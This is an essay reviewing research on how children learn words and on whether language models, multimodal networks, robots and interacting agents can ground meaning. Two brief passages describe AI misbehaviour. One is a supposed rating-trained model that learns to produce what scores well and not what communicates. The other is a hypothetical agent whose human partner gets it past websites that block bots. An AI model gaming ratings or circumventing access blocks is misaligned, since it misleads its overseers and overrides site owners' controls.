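The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that children bring two sets of skills to language at about age one. *Intention reading* includes following someone's gaze, paying attention to an object together with them, and working out what they are trying to do. *Pattern finding* means noticing what different experiences have in common. According to *The usage-based theory of language acquisition*, both sets of skills evolved for other purposes before humans had language.

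*Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) gives an example of how the skills combine. A child's teddy bear disappears from view and somebody says "bear gone". She guesses that the whole phrase is about the bear's disappearance. Later a ball rolls away and she hears "ball gone". By comparing the two events, she can work out what each word contributes. When someone then holds out a hand and says "gimme bear", she already knows "bear", which makes the speaker's intention easier to guess. Children can also guess wrong. One Flemish toddler heard adults say "goed weekend" as they left his nursery, and began saying it at home whenever he left the room to fetch a toy.

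The best-known evidence for intention reading comes from experiments in which a speaker names something the child is not looking at. Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, tested 48 infants aged 14 to 19 months. The experimenter looked at a toy and named it with an unfamiliar word. Sometimes this was the toy the infant was already looking at, and sometimes it was a different one. Half the infants then heard questions such as "Where's the peri?" The other half heard "Where's the one you like?", so that Baldwin could check that the first group were not just choosing their favourites.

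When the experimenter named whichever of two toys the infant was not looking at, infants of 18 and 19 months chose the correct toy, but the younger ones did not. A learner that linked each word to whatever it was looking at would have chosen the wrong toy, so the older infants must have used something about the speaker to choose.

This is the main empirical case that language learning uses cognitive abilities that exist before language. The arguments from Goodman, Gold and Chomsky start with what the data leave open and infer that the learner must contribute something. In these experiments, changing where the speaker looks changes what the child learns. Infants also seem to care about other people's attention before they can say much. In *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007) argue that 12-month-olds who point at something for an adult are trying to influence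 what is in the adult's mind. In *The social-pragmatic theory of word learning*, Tomasello concludes that children need flexible social skills to learn words, but no constraints specific to language.

Word learning may not always work like this. Between six and nine months of age, infants start to connect words with things they can see, about a year before Baldwin's infants could follow a speaker's gaze away from their own toy. The first words may therefore depend on something simpler.

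### Whether infants read minds or follow eyes

In *Grounding Word Learning in Space*, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues (2011) think the simpler mechanism might explain the later successes too. They repeated another of Baldwin's experiments, in which a child repeatedly sees one toy on the left of a table and another on the right. The experimenter then hides each toy in a bucket on its own side, looks into one bucket and says "Modi!" Later, with both toys in the middle of the table, the experimenter asks for the modi. Children of 16 to 18 months chose the toy from that bucket 73 per cent of the time. When the toys had swapped sides during the earlier viewings, the figure was 48 per cent, no better than guessing, even though the experimenter had looked into the bucket just as clearly.

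Two variations of the experiment weaken the explanation that children understood exactly what the experimenter meant but lost track of which toy was in which bucket. In the first, the experimenter used no buckets, held out a hand to one side of the empty table, snapped their fingers and said the word. Children still chose the toy they had seen on that side 67 per cent of the time. In the second, the experimenter made the intended toy obvious by pointing at it in plain view and naming it, but it was on the side where the other toy had always been. Only 41 per cent chose it, compared with 79 per cent of children who had not seen the toys before. Samuelson and colleagues conclude that a gaze or a gesture draws the child's attention to a place, and that she links the word to whatever she remembers being there.

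Other evidence is harder to explain by attention and association. *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* describes an experiment in which toddlers heard a new word paired with a new object. They learned the word if the adult who said it was attending to the object with them, but not if they couldn't see the adult and believed she was on the telephone. Yet children can also learn from speech not addressed to them. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found that Tseltal infants, from a Mayan community in Mexico, knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing. Children who overhear speech may still be reading intentions, since they can watch two other people greet each other and work out what they are doing.

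If Samuelson and colleagues are right about every experiment of this kind, children still rely on cognition to learn words, because they use spatial attention and memory, which are cognitive processes that exist before language. The dispute is about how much a child has to understand about other minds. It does not settle whether a learner that never looks at a speaker could reach the same result from a large enough record of what children see and hear.

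### What a child's words come with

In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) compare the language children receive with what language models receive. Children hear speech with intonation and see gestures, while models learn mostly from what adults have written for other adults. Children also talk, and their attempts to speak and their understanding affect each other. Cuskley and colleagues conclude that a model's success is not evidence about how humans learn language, although they accept that it contradicts the claim that learning anything like language requires inborn linguistic knowledge.

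Language models need thousands of times more words than children do, but Beuls and Van Eecke call this comparison virtually meaningless because the words children hear come with situations that help to explain them. Children may therefore need fewer words because they have better methods, better data or both. One way to find out is to give a simple learner some of a child's data.

### One child's video

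Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period and gave them 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, such as "You want to pour that in the bucket?"

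One part of their network turns a frame into a vector, and another turns an utterance into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. The researchers first trained the visual part on the video without any words. They then trained the network to match each frame with the utterance that the boy heard at the time. If v is a frame's vector and u is the vector of its own utterance, the probability of a correct match is

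P(u | v) = exp(v·u/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·uⱼ/τ)

The sum covers all the utterances in the current batch, and the constant τ controls how sharply the network distinguishes good matches from bad ones. Training raises this probability, which pulls matching vectors together and pushes the others apart. Word2vec learns to distinguish real pairs of words from fake ones in a similar way, but it uses neighbouring words instead of pictures. The network has no information about where the speaker was looking and no mechanism for guessing what anyone meant.

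In each test question, the network received a word and had to choose between four pictures, so guessing would give 25 per cent. The table gives its accuracy on 22 categories from the boy's own surroundings and on 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background:

| System | Boy's surroundings | White background |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Same network, frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7 | 25.6 |
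| Same network, untrained visual part | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6 | 90.7 |

A learner that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 62 per cent, which is roughly the first result. The network did nearly as well as CLIP on that test, probably in part because some of the frames are ambiguous. The second result is what one would expect from a learner that knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest. The network had learned what a ball looks like in this boy's house much better than what balls look like in general.

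The network's mistakes also show the limits of learning by association. The boy's parents mostly mentioned his hands when he was playing with sand, so the network linked "hand" to pictures of sand. This is a small case of the problem Quine raised with "gavagai". A child who saw his father look at or touch the hand could have used that cue to tell the two apart.

Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, extended the study to more than 500 hours of video from three children, using software to transcribe the speech. The original network's training frames came from the same videos as the test pictures. To check whether this overlap mattered, they trained a network only on other videos of the same boy. It scored 57.1 per cent, almost exactly the same as a network trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos. Training on about three and a half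 times as much data as the original study raised accuracy only a little, to 63.2 per cent.

On a new test with 41 categories, networks trained on three children's recordings scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent, depending on the child. On white backgrounds, the networks trained on one child's recordings scored about 37 per cent, and those trained on the other two children's scored around 30. The lowest score on the new test came from the recordings of a girl whose parents often talked to each other about things she could not see. Vong and Lake suggest that the scores depend on the number of moments when the words fit the scene. This is plausible, but there are only three children, and the girl's recordings had almost as many of these moments (3,223) as those of the boy whose network scored 49 per cent (3,514).

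These studies are good evidence that a learner with no social skills can connect some nouns to what they refer to. They are much weaker evidence about verbs, because a still frame rarely shows whether someone is pushing or pulling. The network also worked from transcripts, in which the words were already separated.

Vong and colleagues also acknowledge that the network benefited from the boy's actions, attention and dealings with other people. He turned towards things and picked them up, and his parents talked about what he was doing. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* points out that infants constantly move in ways that create the views they need, and cites an eye-tracking study of toy play in which infants who heard an object's name tended to settle on a single object. A head camera records the results of those movements but not which object the infant chose. The network therefore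 learned without cognition of its own, but from data that a child's cognition had helped to produce, much as a text-only model learns from sentences that people wrote for a reason.

### Whether pictures help with language itself

Learning to connect "ball" to pictures of balls does not necessarily improve the rest of a model's language. Vong and Lake found some evidence that one ability can improve without the other. When they also trained a network to predict the next word, it became no better at choosing pictures, but its judgements of which words are similar moved closer to people's. The network apparently learned something about inferential role from word order and neighbouring words that it had not learned from the pictures.

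Researchers have also tested whether pictures improve what a model learns from a small amount of text. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas reported in 2024 that pictures help models learn word meanings, but almost only when text is scarce. BabyLM, an annual competition, limits entrants to between 10 million and 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child might hear. The 2024 round included a track for models that also trained on images, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models.

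Training on pictures as well as text has improved small models' language less than one might expect if text lacked most of meaning. Text may already contain much of what pictures would add, current methods may use pictures badly, or the tests may mainly measure grammar and relations between words, which models learn well from text. These results are about inferential role and don't weaken the evidence that models can learn reference from paired images.

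### Agents that learn by talking to each other

Beuls and Van Eecke think that adding pictures still leaves out the most important part of a child's situation, that people talk to her for a purpose. They describe two experiments in which programs learn language by using it.

In the first, ten programs start with no words. Two of them face a scene of three to ten objects, such as coloured blocks, and one, the speaker, has to get the other, the listener, to pick out one object. The speaker uses the word in its vocabulary that best distinguishes that object, or invents one, such as "demoxu". The listener chooses an object, and the speaker then indicates the right one. If the word worked, both programs strengthen it and weaken its competitors. Each also shifts its own meaning for the word towards that object.

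After a million of these exchanges, the programs, each using about 47 words, succeeded 99.65 per cent of the time on new scenes of blocks. One program used "demoxu" mostly for small round objects. The method worked equally well for wines described by their chemistry, where "zapose" came to mean roughly "medium dry".

In the second experiment, a learner answers English questions about scenes of blocks. A tutor asks "How many blocks are there?" and, when the learner fails, gives the answer, 4. The learner then searches for a series of operations that produces 4 in this scene, such as finding the objects, keeping the cubes and counting them. It stores this series as a guess about what the question meant. After "How many spheres are there?" it compares the two questions and forms a general pattern, "How many Xs are there?", along with separate meanings for "block" and "sphere". If the first scene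 also contained four metal objects, the learner might guess that "blocks" means metal things. Later scenes would expose the mistake, and the wrong meaning would lose strength. After about 25,000 exchanges, the learner answered almost every question correctly.

Beuls and Van Eecke built a great deal into their programs. Those in the first experiment receive each block as a list of 20 measurements, so they never have to find an object in a picture. They were also programmed with the rules of the game, including what it means to indicate an object. The learner in the second experiment starts with concepts of colour, size and material, and with operations for filtering and counting. It treats every question as having an answer it can calculate from the scene. This is a kind of intention reading, but with a fixed list of possible intentions, whereas a child has to discover what people might want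 from her. The second experiment therefore departs from *blank start*, the idea that the learner begins with no concepts or mental abilities.

It is also less clear that the learner needed a conversation. The tutor took its questions from an existing collection, regardless of what the learner had said. A recording of the same scenes, questions and answers would probably have taught the learner as much. The answers may have mattered most, because they linked each question to a fact about the scene. Interaction matters more in the first experiment, because the programs create the language as they go. Xie and Alanwar mention a similar result with people who communicate by drawing. The drawings turn into arbitrary symbols only if the partners can give each other feedback, and outsiders cannot read these symbols.

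Beuls and Van Eecke argue that language learned this way would avoid the faults of language models, such as inventing facts, because every word serves a purpose in the world. These experiments can't test that claim, since the programs communicate only about what is in front of them. Beuls and Van Eecke do not expect the approach to rival language models soon.

### Systems trained on pictures, ratings and results

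Developers now train the leading language models on images, human ratings and the results of the models' own actions, none of which the octopus had. A model that runs its own programs or uses other software receives the results, such as an error from its code, so its behaviour partly determines its data, as a child's does.

Beuls and Van Eecke doubt that ratings can replace a real conversation. They compare training on ratings to rewarding shop staff for the number of times the door opens. The number is a good sign of how busy the shop is until staff are paid for it, which gives them a reason to open and close the door themselves. A model trained on ratings similarly learns to produce what scores well, which may differ from what gets a message across. Checks on the results of actions are harder to satisfy by accident, but developers have them mainly for tasks that software can score.

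Developers also use language models to control robots. According to Xie and Alanwar, most systems that combine several kinds of data convert images, sounds and robot actions into tokens, which a language model processes along with the words. A robot that followed instructions this way could turn words into actions, which is at least part of what Bender and Koller's octopus needed when the bear appeared.

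Success at a task does not by itself show that a system understood the instruction. Xie and Alanwar trained programs to control a robot from images and instructions. In a scene where several tasks were possible and only the instruction indicated which one, a program carried out the right task in 97 per cent of trials. In other scenes, the layout of the objects had always been enough to identify the task. When the researchers gave a different instruction there, the program followed it in none of the trials. A single program trained on both kinds of scene succeeded in 98 per cent of trials in the first kind, but never followed the changed instruction in the second. A program of another type followed the changed instruction in 28 per cent of trials and completed neither task in 42 per cent.

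The programs had received words, pictures and actions together, yet in some scenes the words had no influence on what they did. Training rewarded the right movements, and the programs could predict those from the layout without using the sentence. Data that pair words with the world can teach reference only if the learner needs the words to do the task. A convincing test of a robot would therefore keep the scene fixed and change the instruction.

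Like current chatbots, these programs learn from more than text, so their successes are little evidence of what text alone can teach. But the score of 97 per cent in the scene where only the instruction identified the task makes it harder to defend the claim that a system trained by gradient descent can never connect words to actions. These additions do not refute *mindless training*, the claim that the learning procedure is not a cognitive process, because the same procedure adjusts the weights whether the error comes from a missing word, a low rating or a robot that fell over. People still supply the captions and ratings, and usually the goals.

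### Whether pixels are only more symbols

Someone who agrees with Searle will say that none of this matters, because a camera's signals are only more meaningless symbols. If a learner can't get meaning from one kind of uninterpreted data, adding another kind should not help.

The shuffled version of Vong's network is a direct test of part of this reply. It received the same frames and utterances as the original, but not the information about which went with which, and it performed at chance. The original network learned from the pairing to pick out a ball when given the word "ball", and that pairing is what Bender and Koller said text lacks. A learner given examples of both sides of a relation is in a different position from one given only one side, even if both sides consist of numbers.

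A child's eyes receive only patterns of light, which her retina turns into electrical signals. If the network can't learn what "ball" refers to because it matches the word with patterns of light and not with balls, then brains have the same difficulty. Searle would reply that brains have something else, which produces understanding. He may be right, but then what the network lacks is not a kind of data, and no experiment with cameras or robots would count for or against his view.

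### Grounding without a body

A different reply accepts that symbols need a connection to something outside them but denies that the learner needs a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Their argument is:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
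2. Apart from prediction, these abilities require grounding, because the agent needs feedback from something outside its symbols.
3. A digital environment with consistent rules can supply that feedback.
4. So intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

For example, they imagine a language model that works on the internet. It writes and runs its own code, keeps notes in files, and tries to earn a set amount of money by selling software. A human partner, acting only on its instructions, handles payments and gets it past websites that block bots. The model would learn which of its actions brought in money without being in any physical place.

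The argument depends heavily on its first step, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. The argument is also about intelligence, and does not carry over easily to word meaning. Their agent could learn what "file", "delete" and "password" refer to by using files and passwords, perhaps better than many people do. It would have no comparable contact with anything heavy or sticky. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may need a body, but reply that intelligence does not need physical intuition. That reply does not help explain how a learner grasps "heavy".

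Kennington (2023), in *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning*, argues that having a body matters for learning meaning. In his view, the muscle memory of throwing is part of what "throw" means, and children learn to recognise other people's intentions by acting on their own intentions. For example, a child who has reached for things can understand why someone else is reaching. He tried to give a computer model a similar start by connecting it to small toy robots.

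Kennington's first claim seems too strong if it is about reference. A person paralysed from birth can presumably use "throw" to refer to throwing, and can tell when someone is doing it. She would lack the muscle memory, which may be part of a fuller concept, much as a blind person who knows that flamingos are pink lacks the experience of seeing pink. His second claim matters more for acquisition, because it would make a body necessary for learning to read intentions, and so for learning words as Tomasello describes. But Vong's network learned some nouns without reading intentions or having a body, so the claim applies at most to how children learn and to words that a simpler learner cannot learn.

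The internet agent cannot show that grounding without a body is enough to acquire a language either. Ma and Narayanan start it with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of writing by people who have bodies. A fairer test would place an untrained network in a digital world and measure which words it could learn from the consequences of its own actions.
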